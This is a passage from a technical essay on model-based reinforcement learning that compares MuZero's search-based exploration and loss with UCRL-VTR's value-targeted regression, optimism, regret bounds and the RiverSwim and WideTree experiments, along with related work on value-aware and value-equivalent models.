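MuZero uses the visit counts both to choose the next move and as the policy target, but they are a crude record of what a search has found. Suppose the one visit to firing came last and returned a value of 220, the highest in the tree. Firing would still get only 2% of the policy target, whereas the exact solution of Grill and colleagues' problem, with the prior at its original 0.01, would give it about 57%. Grill and colleagues list this lag between values and counts as one of three weaknesses. The other two are that counts from a small number of simulations can express only coarse probabilities, and that actions the search never reaches get no improvement.

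They replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in all three places where MuZero uses them: the search, the choice of move and the policy target. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, a scaled-down MuZero did much worse than the modified version with 5 simulations per move. The gap had mostly closed by 24 simulations, and at 50 MuZero did nearly as well. When they made the changes one at a time, the new policy target accounted for most of the gain at 5 simulations, and the new search for most of the small gain at 50. They had tuned the settings for the unmodified MuZero on this game, which makes the comparison more convincing. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) later matched MuZero's Atari scores with regularised policy updates and no deep search, though it kept a learned model to help with training.

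Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that Dirichlet noise can make a good policy worse, because it disturbs the prior even when the prior is already right. Searching only the most likely actions without noise can also make the policy worse. In their counterexample, three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average, but a search with two simulations that examines the two most likely actions and takes the better one earns 0.

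Their replacement, Gumbel MuZero, samples the actions to search without replacement:

1. Draw a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution for each action, and add it to the logarithm of the action's probability.
2. Keep the actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing them one after another from the policy and never drawing the same one twice.
3. Search these actions, add an increasing function of each one's value to its total from step 1, and choose the highest.

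With two simulations in the counterexample, the probability that the third action is one of the two drawn is $0.2 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.49$. If the value term is large enough to decide the choice, the average reward is about 0.49 instead of 0.2.

If the action values are correct, this never does worse than the policy. For any draw of the random numbers, the action with the highest total in step 1 is an ordinary sample from the policy, and step 3 can replace it only with an action of equal or higher value. In MuZero, whether the action values are correct depends on the learned model.

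When there are enough simulations, the root search proceeds in rounds and drops the worse half of the actions after each one. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations. pUCT's root rule comes from a method that limits the total loss over all trials. But a poor simulated move does no harm in the actual game, so Danihelka and colleagues argue that only the quality of the final choice should count. Their policy target also treats unvisited actions differently, assigning them an estimate of the policy's average value so that a lack of visits doesn't favor or penalize them.

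On a 9-by-9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move during training, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, which is compatible with Schrittwieser and colleagues' earlier finding that it could learn the game with 6, fewer than the game's 8 actions. On the full-size Go board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. The weaknesses of the original search therefore matter mainly when there are few simulations, and they probably did MuZero little harm in the 2019 experiments, which used 50 or more.

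DeepMind now recommends the Gumbel version to users of Mctx, its open-source search library. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) still cites Grill and colleagues' analysis alongside MuZero. MuZero's own exploration has changed less. Ruas Vaz's 2025 bachelor's thesis on improving it still describes the standard mechanism as visit counts and a temperature. Even Gumbel MuZero samples from the visit counts for the first 30 moves of each board game in training, because Danihelka and colleagues found that this helped.

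### Is it smart exploration?

Oren (2022), in *Deep Exploration by Planning With Uncertainty in Deep Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the approach of this family of algorithms "rudimentary, uninformed random exploration". "Rudimentary" and "random" seem right, but "uninformed" is a little harsh, because the search screens the random suggestions. If noise leads the search to consider a move that loses the queen, and the model predicts the loss, the move gets few visits and MuZero seldom plays it. Epsilon-greedy exploration would be as likely to play it as any other move. The search can also combine familiar moves into a sequence that the agent has never played, which produces new experience without any noise.

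But the screening relies on the model, and exploration matters most where the model has learned least. In the boat game from the first section, the model has been trained on small penalties for going right and never on the treasure. The rescaling makes this worse. When the only differences in value are penalties of a few thousandths, it stretches them over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the search avoids them as strongly as it would avoid losing thousands of points. If going right still received a fifth of the visits in every cell, MuZero at a temperature of 1 would reach the chest once in about ten million episodes, compared with once in 1,024 for pressing buttons at random.

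This hand calculation leaves out the start of training, when the network's policy is close to uniform and MuZero plays almost at random. In those early games, MuZero would probably find the treasure with ten rows, but it would not with fifty. Each new search also draws fresh noise, so MuZero cannot commit to a long trip. Oren and colleagues report that AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve variants of this game.

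MuZero explores by dithering, and its planner filters the results. Ayoub and colleagues wrote in their preprint that MuZero uses no smart exploration technique of any kind. That is fair if "smart" means directed at what the agent doesn't yet know about the environment, but too strong if it covers any method better than blind randomness. In the published version they make only the narrower claim about optimistic planning, which needs no such qualification.

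## Value-targeted regression and why its guarantee needs optimism

The MuZero paper tests its algorithm on games but proves no limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning. UCRL-VTR has such a limit. Ayoub and colleagues developed it from UCRL, an older optimistic algorithm for small environments, by changing the test for whether a transition model is consistent with the data. The agent plays episodes of $H$ steps and knows the reward for every action in every state. It starts with a family $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate transition models that includes the true one, but it doesn't know which one that is.

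### One episode of UCRL-VTR

1. Take the set $B_k$ of models that are still consistent with the data. Before the first episode, this is the whole family.
2. Work out, for each model in the set, the highest total reward a player could expect if that model were true. Keep the model $P_k$ with the highest figure.
3. Compute the value $V_{h,k}(s)$ of every state at every step $h$ under $P_k$, working backwards from the end of the episode, and play the best action according to these values.
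4. After each move, record the state, the action and the value $V_{h+1,k}(s_{h+1})$ of the state reached.
5. At the end of the episode, find the model whose predicted values have the smallest total squared error over all the moves so far.
6. Keep the models whose predictions are close to those of this best-fitting model. They form the next set, $B_{k+1}$.

Step 5 is value-targeted regression. With $i$ running over the past episodes, the best-fitting model is

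$$\hat P_{k+1} = \arg\min_{P' \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s_h^i, a_h^i)\, V_{h+1,i}(s') - V_{h+1,i}(s_{h+1}^i) \Big)^2$$

The inner sum is the value that the candidate model predicts after the move, and the last term is the value of the state that the agent reached. Step 6 then keeps

$$B_{k+1} = \Big\{ P' \in \mathcal{P} : \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( \sum_{s'} \big[ P' - \hat P_{k+1} \big](s' \mid s_h^i, a_h^i)\, V_{h+1,i}(s') \Big)^2 \le \beta_{k+1} \Big\}$$

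The threshold $\beta$ is large enough that the true model stays in the set with high probability.

Suppose an agent in the middle of a three-state river tries to swim right ten times. It drifts back once, stays in place six times and moves ahead three times. If those outcomes have values of 1, 2 and 6, the recorded values average 3.1, and any model that predicts 3.1 fits them best. The probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give that prediction, but so do 0.58, 0 and 0.42, which rule out the most common outcome. Planning with either model gives the same result while the values stay the same. If later learning changes them to 1, 3 and 5, the models predict 3.4 and 2.68, and the agent can learn from new attempts which is closer.

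With a threshold of 2.5, the set after these ten attempts contains the models that predict between 2.6 and 3.6, and an optimistic planner would use 3.6. After a thousand attempts with the same average, the range would be 3.05 to 3.15, so optimism would hardly change the plan.

### The case for value targets, and two doubts

Ayoub and colleagues give three reasons for fitting models this way. An environment's dynamics can be complicated, so a model with limited capacity should focus on the aspects that matter for the task. Predicting a single number should also be easier than estimating a probability distribution over states made up of many numbers. Finally, the squared error comes from an upper bound on the regret, so a model with a small error should lead to small regret.

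"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression" raises two doubts about its own method. The value estimates are wrong at first, and a model fitted to them might never become good enough. The method also ignores which state the agent reached, and discarding that information may slow learning.

The proof shows that wrong values don't bias the regression towards a false model. Whatever function $V$ the agent uses, the next state comes from the true model $P$, so the recorded value equals $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ on average. The true model therefore has the lowest expected error even if $V$ is badly wrong, although a bad $V$ can make the regression uninformative.

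The answer to the worry about wasted data is weaker, because it relies on comparing upper bounds on regret. The bounds for value targets are about as good as those for competing methods, but Ayoub and colleagues admit that this can't settle the matter, since an algorithm's actual regret may be far below its bound. They also think it quite plausible that some mixture of value targets and next-state targets would do better than value targets alone.

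### What the theorem guarantees

The result is easiest to state for linear mixture models, in which the true transition model is a weighted sum of $d$ known ones:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\, P_j(s' \mid s,a)$$

The agent knows the base models $P_j$ and has to learn the weights $\theta_j$. A network of queues with unknown arrival and service rates comes close to this form. A table of transition probabilities fits it, with one weight for each combination of state, action and next state, so $d = S^2A$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions.

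For such models, the main result is a regret of order $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ after $T$ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is sublinear because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. It depends on the number of states and actions only through $d$. A corollary in the paper states a bound of $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for $K$ episodes, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ because $T = KH$. The general theorem supports the smaller bound, and a separate proof for a version that is easier to compute gives the larger one.

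For other families of models, the theorem replaces the number of weights with the eluder dimension. This is defined using cases, each consisting of a state, an action and a value function. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which, for every case, some two models in the family nearly agree on all the earlier cases but disagree on that one. For linear mixtures it is about $d$, because $d$ well-chosen measurements determine $d$ weights. If a family has a thousand models and each puts the exit behind a different door, the dimension is close to a thousand, because finding one door closed rules out only one model.

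With $d_E$ for the eluder dimension, the main term of the general limit is

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim 4\sqrt{d_E\, \beta\, K H}, \qquad \beta \approx 2H^2 \log(2\mathcal{N}/\delta)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of models that one can tell apart at a fine resolution, and $\delta$ sets the accepted probability of failure. The reasoning is that if the models in the set agree about a move, the agent has little to lose by trusting them, and if they disagree, trying the move rules some of them out. The eluder dimension limits how often they can disagree. For linear mixtures, $\log \mathcal{N}$ is also about $d$, so $\beta$ is about $H^2d$ and the square root comes to $d\sqrt{H^3K}$.

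No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{HdT}$ in every such environment. Ayoub and colleagues derive this lower bound from a known one for tabular environments. They call it close to their upper bound, but with $d = 50$ and $H = 20$ the upper bound is about 140 times the lower one. They leave open which bound is closer to the best achievable regret.

The guarantee also depends on the family of models containing an accurate one. In the published version, Ayoub and colleagues show that if the best model in the family has errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in its transition probabilities, the regret limit gains a term $H^2K\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ becomes larger. This term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode no longer has to approach zero. With 20 steps per episode and rewards of at most 1 per step, the term adds $400\varepsilon$ per episode,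 which at an error of 5% equals the most an agent could earn. A designer who fits a neural network to a complicated game has no assurance that any setting of its parameters gives an error this small.

Planning is a further obstacle. Finding the most favourable model in the set is computationally intractable in general. For linear mixtures, the designers avoid the search by letting the planner pick a different favourable model at every step, which has a closed-form solution:

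$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + X^{\top}\theta_k + \sqrt{\beta_k}\,\sqrt{X^{\top} M_k^{-1} X}$$

The vector $X$ holds the next-state value that each base model predicts, $\theta_k$ holds the fitted weights, and $M_k$ is the sum of $XX^{\top}$ over all past moves. The last term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent gathers data on similar predictions. Since $M_k$ grows only with moves in the real environment, extra simulation can't reduce the bonus. The bonus in MuZero's search depends on simulated visit counts instead.

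### Where the proof uses optimism

The proof compares three quantities in each episode: the optimal value $V_1^*$, the value $V_{1,k}$ that the agent expected from its own plan, and the value $V_1^{\pi_k}$ that its policy really has. The loss splits into two parts:

$$V_1^* - V_1^{\pi_k} = \underbrace{\big(V_1^* - V_{1,k}\big)}_{\text{missed opportunity}} + \underbrace{\big(V_{1,k} - V_1^{\pi_k}\big)}_{\text{disappointment}}$$

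Optimism makes the missed opportunity zero or negative, so the proof can drop it. As long as the true model is in the set, the optimal value under the most favourable model is at least the optimal value under the true one, which gives $V_{1,k} \ge V_1^*$.

The disappointment is something the agent can learn from. Apart from random noise that averages out, it equals

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s'} \big[P_k - P\big](s' \mid s_h^k, a_h^k)\, V_{h+1,k}(s')$$

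Every term is an error in a predicted value at a state and action that occurred in the episode, and the regression measures these same errors. An optimistic agent therefore either receives about as much reward as it predicted, in which case it is playing nearly optimally, or receives less and collects data that shrink the set.

Without optimism, the missed opportunity can stay positive forever. For example, the boat player from the first section who expects nothing from the chest turns left in every episode. The player expects 0 and gets 0, so there is no disappointment. If the chest holds treasure, the missed opportunity is 0.99 each time. Neither more data from the left side of the grid nor better regression reduces it, because the error concerns moves that the player never makes.

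Posterior sampling can also control this part. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability for each possible model, and updates it with the data. Before each episode, the agent draws one model at random according to the current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Given the data so far, the sampled model and the true one have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average and the missed opportunity averages out to zero. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that this method, with no optimistic step added, achieves a regret of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ on linear mixtures, which is the best possible order for models that may change from one step of the episode to the next.

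This guarantee holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, not for each environment separately, and it assumes that the agent samples and plans exactly. Even so, it shows that not every such guarantee needs optimism, though the proof for UCRL-VTR does. More generally, the guarantee requires exploration that responds to uncertainty about the model, which neither epsilon-greedy nor MuZero's mixture of noise and search provides.

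Posterior sampling doesn't need value-targeted regression either, because the agent can update its posterior from the states it observes. *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) still uses the same kind of value-prediction error to bound the regret, and treats it as a sign of how far learning has progressed.

### When every state has the same value

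In the boat game, a player who valued every cell at zero learned nothing from value targets. The same happens with any other constant. Suppose the current value estimate is the same number $c$ for every state. For any candidate model $P'$, the error on any move is then

$$\sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s,a)\, c \; - \; c \; = \; c\Big(\sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s,a) - 1\Big) = 0$$

because probabilities sum to 1. Every model fits perfectly, wherever the move led. The confidence set doesn't shrink either, since the difference between any two models, multiplied by a constant and summed, is also zero. An agent could make a million random moves without learning anything about the dynamics.

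In the tabular experiments described below, the fitted numbers for a state and an action don't have to sum to 1. The agent would therefore learn only that they do sum to 1 if the value were the same positive number in every state, and it would learn nothing if the value were zero everywhere.

The data from such a period also stay useless. In the regression formula, each move keeps the value function of the episode in which it took place, even after the estimates improve. A count of next states, by contrast, remains as useful in later episodes as it was in the first.

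Flat values do no harm among states that are equally good, like the cells below the diagonal in the boat game. They cause trouble when the agent just hasn't found the difference between the states yet, because the regression works the same way in both cases. An optimistic agent is better protected, because its estimates don't fall below the true values while the true model remains in the set. If it gives two states the same low value, neither can be worth more than that. An epsilon-greedy agent lacks this protection, so its values may be flat only because it has never found a reward.

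UCRL-VTR also benefits from being given the reward function. It still has to learn how to reach rewarding states, but its values for the last step of the episode are correct from the start and usually differ between states. Ayoub and colleagues write that the results extend easily to unknown rewards. The agent would then have to be optimistic about rewards as well, because otherwise it could start with the same value for every state, which would make the regression useless.

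### Tighter bounds and other targets

Most of the theoretical work since 2020 has closed the gap between the upper and lower limits. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) changed the regression to give more reliable observations more weight. If a move can lead to states of very different value, a single recorded value is a poor estimate of the average. The paper's algorithm, UCRL-VTR+, therefore estimates the variance of these values and gives observations with higher variance less weight.

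The gain comes from bounding the variance over the whole episode instead of at each step. The variances of the next state's value at the separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total over $H$ steps has variance at most $H^2/4$. The value of the next state can also vary by up to $H$, so bounding each step separately gives $H^2/4$ per step and $H^3/4$ in total. Bounding the sum directly therefore reduces the variance bound by a factor of $H$ and the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

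Zhou and colleagues allow the transition model to differ from step to step, which gives the agent more to learn. In that setting they also prove a lower bound of the same order as their upper limit. Regret there really does grow in proportion to $d$, and not to its square root as the earlier lower bound had allowed. UCRL-VTR+ is also computationally efficient, provided that the agent can compute or sample averages under the base models. With everything expressed in episodes, the limits compare as follows:

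| Algorithm | Transition model | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL-VTR, general theorem | same at every step | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ |
| UCRL-VTR, version with a bonus | same at every step | $d\sqrt{H^4K}$ |
| UCRL-VTR+ | may change from step to step | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ (best possible) |
| Posterior sampling | may change from step to step | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ (on average over the prior) |

A related algorithm, UCRL2-VTR, handles tasks that never end. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs* (Wu, Zhou and Gu, 2021) proves that its regret is of order $d\sqrt{DT}$ and gives a matching lower bound. The diameter $D$ measures how long it takes to get from any state to any other.

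More recent work supports the idea that transitions matter for their effect on value. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) studies models that compute transition probabilities with a logistic formula instead of a weighted sum. Its regret bound depends on how much the optimal value varies among the possible next states, averaged over the agent's path. Where the likely next states are about equally good, errors in the transition model do little harm. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general.

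Theorists haven't settled on value targets, however. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which looks for policies that still work if the dynamics change, presents one algorithm with value targets and one with transition targets. The first has to estimate the model and the values together, from the last step backwards, because each regression needs the values of the following step, while the second can fit its model without them. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) studies linear mixtures in which an adversary may change the rewards between episodes, and fits the model to features of the next state instead of values. This is probably the natural choice in that setting, since a model tuned to one episode's values may be of little use once the rewards have changed.

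### RiverSwim

Ayoub and colleagues tested value targets and optimism separately, in environments small enough to store the model as a table. They combined three kinds of target with two kinds of exploration:

| Target for the model | Optimism | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Next states | UC-MatrixRL | EG-Freq |
| Values | UCRL-VTR | EG-VTR |
| Both | UCRL-Mixed | EG-Mixed |

Fitting next states in a table means counting how often each move led to each next state. The epsilon-greedy results are averages over 30 runs, and the optimistic results are averages over 10. The optimistic agents used the version of planning with a bonus, and their confidence bounds were narrower than those in the general theorem.

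RiverSwim is a chain of states with a current that flows left. The agent starts at the left end, where a small reward is available, and there is a large reward at the right end. Swimming left always works. Swimming right usually leaves the agent where it is, sometimes moves it forward and occasionally moves it back. The preprint uses rivers of 3, 4 and 5 states, with episodes of 12, 16 and 20 steps. The best possible policy earns 5.72, 5.66 and 5.60 per episode respectively.

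UCRL-VTR had much lower regret than the others, which had barely learned a good policy after 100,000 episodes. With epsilon-greedy exploration the order reversed, and EG-VTR did worse than EG-Freq. This is the main evidence that value targets need better exploration than epsilon-greedy.

The researchers also measured how far each model's transition probabilities were from the true ones, giving more weight to moves the agent had made often. The two optimistic agents had fairly accurate models. EG-VTR's model was poor, and so was EG-Freq's, especially in the five-state river. The researchers think UCRL-VTR's model was accurate only because of this particular environment, since its objective doesn't require accurate transition probabilities.

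The flat-value problem probably explains part of EG-VTR's trouble. The agent knows the rewards at the two ends, but its initial model predicts a next-state value of zero for every move, so all the states in between start with a value of zero. When the agent moves between two of these states, EG-VTR learns only that the agent didn't reach either end, whereas EG-Freq would record where the move led.

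UCRL-Mixed computes both bonuses for each state and action and uses the model with the smaller one. On RiverSwim it almost always chose the value-targeted model, and its regret was nearly the same as UCRL-VTR's. The suggested explanation is that the confidence bounds for value targets shrink faster because they tighten around moves that lead to high reward rather than around every transition. EG-Mixed reportedly did about as well as EG-VTR. If so, adding next-state targets did not make up for the missing optimism, which is a little surprising because EG-Freq did better with those targets alone.

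The comparison with epsilon-greedy is less clear because the reported epsilons differ between the preprint and the published version. Ayoub and colleagues tuned epsilon to favour the epsilon-greedy agents, and in the preprint the best value was 0.01. In the published version, which covers only the five-state river, they report 0.2 for EG-VTR and 0.12 for EG-Freq. The task appears to be the same, and they don't explain the change in either version. The change could matter a great deal. An agent that otherwise swims left would swim right four times in a row in roughly one in 100 million episodes with an epsilon of 0.01, and in about one in 600 with an epsilon of 0.2. The conclusion about EG-VTR is the same in both versions, which makes it somewhat more credible, but an agent that started with a large epsilon and reduced it over time might have done better than one with either fixed value.

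The theorem's limits on regret are so loose that they give almost no information about these runs. A five-state river with two actions has $d = 50$, so after the 50,000 episodes in the published plot, the smaller of the two limits is $50\sqrt{20^3 \times 50{,}000}$, or one million, even without constants and logarithms. An agent that earned nothing would have a regret of only 280,000. The limit becomes informative after about 640,000 episodes, and UCRL-VTR learned far sooner.

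### WideTree

Ayoub and colleagues designed the second environment, WideTree, to bring out the advantages of value targets. Each episode has two steps. The agent first chooses between two states. In either state, it then chooses between two actions, each of which leads at random to one of two final states. Everything that follows one of the first choices earns a reward of 1, and everything that follows the other earns 0. The version with eleven states has eight final states, but after the first choice, the final state the agent reaches doesn't affect the reward.

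UCRL-VTR quickly found the right first choice, although its model of the environment was as poor as EG-VTR's. UC-MatrixRL was the slowest of the four main agents because it kept exploring the second step. The difference comes from the bonus formulas. No reward follows the second step, so every next state there has a value of zero, which makes the value-targeted bonus zero. UC-MatrixRL's bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action, even when the choice doesn't affect the reward, so it has to try all the second actions many times.

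The result shows that an agent can act well with a model that is wrong about most of the environment. It doesn't show how often this advantage matters, because the environment was built so that none of the difficult dynamics affect the reward. In an environment where most details affect the outcome, UC-MatrixRL's extra exploration would be less wasteful.

WideTree provides less evidence about epsilon-greedy. EG-VTR and EG-Freq did equally badly there, but with epsilon fixed at 0.1 they make the wrong first choice at least 5% of the time, however much they have learned. Over the 10,000 episodes in the published plot, that alone loses them 500 points. Ayoub and colleagues chose this epsilon to make EG-Freq's model about as accurate as UC-MatrixRL's, not to minimise regret. Both agents may have learned the right choice early on and kept losing points to forced random moves. Because the two did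 equally badly in WideTree, the finding that value targets do worse than next-state targets without optimism comes from RiverSwim alone, in rivers of at most five states.

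## Where MuZero's loss matches value-targeted regression and where it differs

Suppose an agent takes an action $a$ in state $s_t$ and reaches $s_{t+1}$. In UCRL-VTR, a candidate model $P'$ then has the error

$$\Big(\sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s_t,a)\,V(s') - V(s_{t+1})\Big)^2$$

In a board game, MuZero's value error after one imagined step is

$$\Big(v\big(g(h(o_1,\dots,o_t),a)\big) - z_{t+1}\Big)^2$$

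where $v$ is the value output of the prediction function. Both formulas compare the value that the model predicts after the action with an estimate based on real play. Neither checks whether the model predicted the right state. In this sense, Ayoub and colleagues are right that MuZero uses value-targeted regression. Most of the details differ, however:

| | UCRL-VTR | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | known in advance | learned (no reward loss in board games) |
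| Value function | fixed during the regression | trained together with the model |
| States | real | hidden |
| Prediction | average over possible next states | one next hidden state |
| Steps ahead | one | up to five |
| Target | estimated value of the state reached | ten rewards plus a search value, or the final result |
| Other targets | none | search policy |
| Data | all past moves | recent games |
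| Outcome | a set of plausible models | one model |

### What happens to the guarantee

Some of these differences probably matter little for UCRL-VTR's proof. Ayoub and colleagues consider unknown rewards an easy extension and write that the proof can handle other targets alongside the values, so the policy loss need not be an obstacle.

Predicting several steps ahead is harmless in a deterministic game but can mislead the model in a random one. Suppose the agent sees a coin land, then presses left for heads or right for tails. During training, MuZero's model receives the recorded button presses but not the result of the toss. Pressing left always goes with heads in the data, so the model can learn that pressing left produces heads. UCRL-VTR avoids this mistake because it predicts one step at a time, from an action the agent chose before the outcome.

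The value function is a bigger obstacle, because MuZero has no fixed value function on which to compare two settings of its network, and no setting counts as the true model. UCRL-VTR tests every candidate model on the same function over real states, so the true model has the lowest expected error however bad that function is. In MuZero, each update changes both the dynamics function and the prediction function. If a predicted value is too low, training can raise it by changing either one.

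Another difference is that UCRL-VTR's target depends only on the state reached, while MuZero's depends on what the agent did afterwards. If MuZero reaches a winning chess position and then loses the game through a randomly chosen move, the target for the winning position is −1. Over many games, the targets for a position average out to its value under the policies that played them. No policy can have a higher value than the best one, so this average is at most $V^*$, whereas UCRL-VTR's proof needs estimates that are at least $V^*$.

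Finally, MuZero fits one model and doesn't track which other models fit the data. It also discards old games, whereas UCRL-VTR's confidence set sums errors over all past moves. Even if DeepMind had matched every other row of the table, an agent with a single fitted model and no other response to uncertainty could still turn left forever in the boat game. The regret guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to MuZero. The theory that connects the two algorithms covers model fitting but not exploration.

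### Value-aware model learning

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that fitting a full probability model is "an overkill" because it ignores the decisions the model is for. Their alternative, value-aware model learning or VAML, has a circular problem to solve, which *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes: the agent needs a model to solve the task, but has to solve the task to know which errors in the model matter. VAML's answer is to choose a family $\mathcal{F}$ of possible value functions and minimise the worst error over all of them:

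$$\max_{V \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \sum_{s'} \big[P' - P\big](s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)^2$$

The two river models from the previous section gave the same prediction under the first value function but predicted 3.4 and 2.68 under the second. If the model that predicts 3.4 is correct, the other's error is zero for the first value function and $0.72^2 \approx 0.52$ for the second. VAML uses the larger error, so it can reject the wrong model before the agent's own estimates have changed.

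Finding the worst case can be a hard optimisation problem, so Farahmand (2018) dropped the maximum in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (IterVAML). Planning algorithms usually improve their value estimates in rounds, and IterVAML fits the model to the current estimate in each round.

This is very close to UCRL-VTR's regression. The agent doesn't know the true $P$, so UCRL-VTR uses the value of the state reached instead. On average, its squared error is

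$$\Big( \sum_{s'} \big[P' - P\big](s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{P}\big(V(s')\big)$$

The expected value-targeted regression loss is the IterVAML error plus a term that depends on the environment and not on the candidate model, so both methods prefer the same models. UCRL-VTR, Ayoub and colleagues' algorithm, adds a confidence set and optimistic planning. If MuZero's scores are evidence for value targets, they are therefore as much evidence for IterVAML as for UCRL-VTR.

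Farahmand recommends value-aware fitting especially when no model in the family is accurate, because the model must then get some things wrong, and those should be the unimportant ones. UCRL-VTR's main theorem, by contrast, assumes that the family contains the true model. MuZero uses a neural network and plays complicated games, so its situation seems closer to the case Farahmand had in mind.

### Value equivalence

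Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which models are interchangeable for a planner. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes a function $v$ over states and looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if this calculation gives the same result in the model and in the environment for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. The true model is always value equivalent. As the two sets grow, fewer other models are, until only the true one is left.

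In a river with three states and two actions, a transition table has 12 free numbers, two for each state-action pair. Requiring the right average for one non-constant value function adds an equation for each pair and leaves at most six free numbers, and a second, suitably different function leaves none. A constant function rules out no model, which is another form of the flat-value problem from the previous section.

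In every episode, UCRL-VTR adds a value function to those its model must predict, but it checks each one only on that episode's moves. The functions MuZero's model must predict are harder to specify. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that they include the separate outputs for the value and the components of the policy. In Go, the policy alone would then supply up to 362 functions of the position. Grimm and colleagues suggest that combining many policies with many functions may explain why MuZero performed better than earlier value-equivalent methods. If so, part of its success comes from targets that UCRL-VTR doesn't have.

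The policy targets would probably be less useful in a game where the agent has found no reward. When the values are nearly equal across actions, the search's visit counts mostly follow the network's prior and the added noise, so they contain little information about the game.

The 2020 paper also compared value-equivalent models with models fitted to next states by maximum likelihood. The environments were a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and a cart that balances a pole. The researchers limited the models' capacity, fitted both kinds to the same data, and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The policies from the value-equivalent models did better throughout, especially when capacity was small.

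All the data came from an agent acting uniformly at random, so value-aware fitting doesn't always need data from an optimistic agent. But the researchers supplied the value functions, so the learner did not have to find useful ones itself. In some tests these were the true value functions of randomly generated policies, and in others they were sampled from the functions the agent could represent. EG-VTR, the epsilon-greedy agent that failed in RiverSwim, had only its own estimates.

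### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

Choosing the set of functions is awkward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoided the choice by letting the lookahead run indefinitely. The starting function then no longer matters, and the condition becomes that each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model and in the environment.

Proper value equivalence allows many wrong models even if $\Pi$ contains every policy. In one such model of the four-rooms grid, the agent could move diagonally, which the real environment forbids, yet every policy still had its correct value. All these models are good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

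Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss controls this kind of error. The version leaves out the policy loss and keeps the squared errors of the values and rewards over $K$ imagined steps. If $\ell$ is this loss and $\pi$ is the policy that MuZero plays, then

$$\big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\rVert^2 \le C\; \mathbb{E}[\ell]$$

On the left, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K$ runs the model for $K$ steps and then uses the policy's true values for the remaining return. If the result equals the true value in every state, the model is properly value equivalent for that policy. The argument is that the loss is at least as large as the squared gaps between the average targets and the average predictions, and that the model's value error is at most a weighted sum of the same gaps.

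*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls proper value equivalence the variant that fits MuZero's training objective most directly, and He and colleagues cite the bound as an explicit link between the theory and MuZero's strong results. The link is real, but it depends on several simplifications:

- The loss is a squared error, while MuZero uses cross-entropy in Atari.
- The search's value estimate equals the network's.
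- The worst error in the value function is at most $g$ times the typical error, for some constant $g$.
- All the data come from the current policy, while MuZero also trains on games played by older ones.

The constant $C$ is also large. It equals $a(a+K+2)$, where

$$a = \gamma^K\,\frac{g+\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}$$

and $n$ is the number of real rewards in each value target. The constant $g$ can't be smaller than 1. With $g=1$ and MuZero's Atari settings of $K=5$, $n=10$ and $\gamma=0.997$, $a$ is about 66 and $C$ about 4,800. An average loss of 1 would then guarantee only that the model's value error is below about 69. In board games the discount factor is 1, so the formula divides by zero. A separate argument could probably cover that case, since the target there is the final result and involves no estimate.

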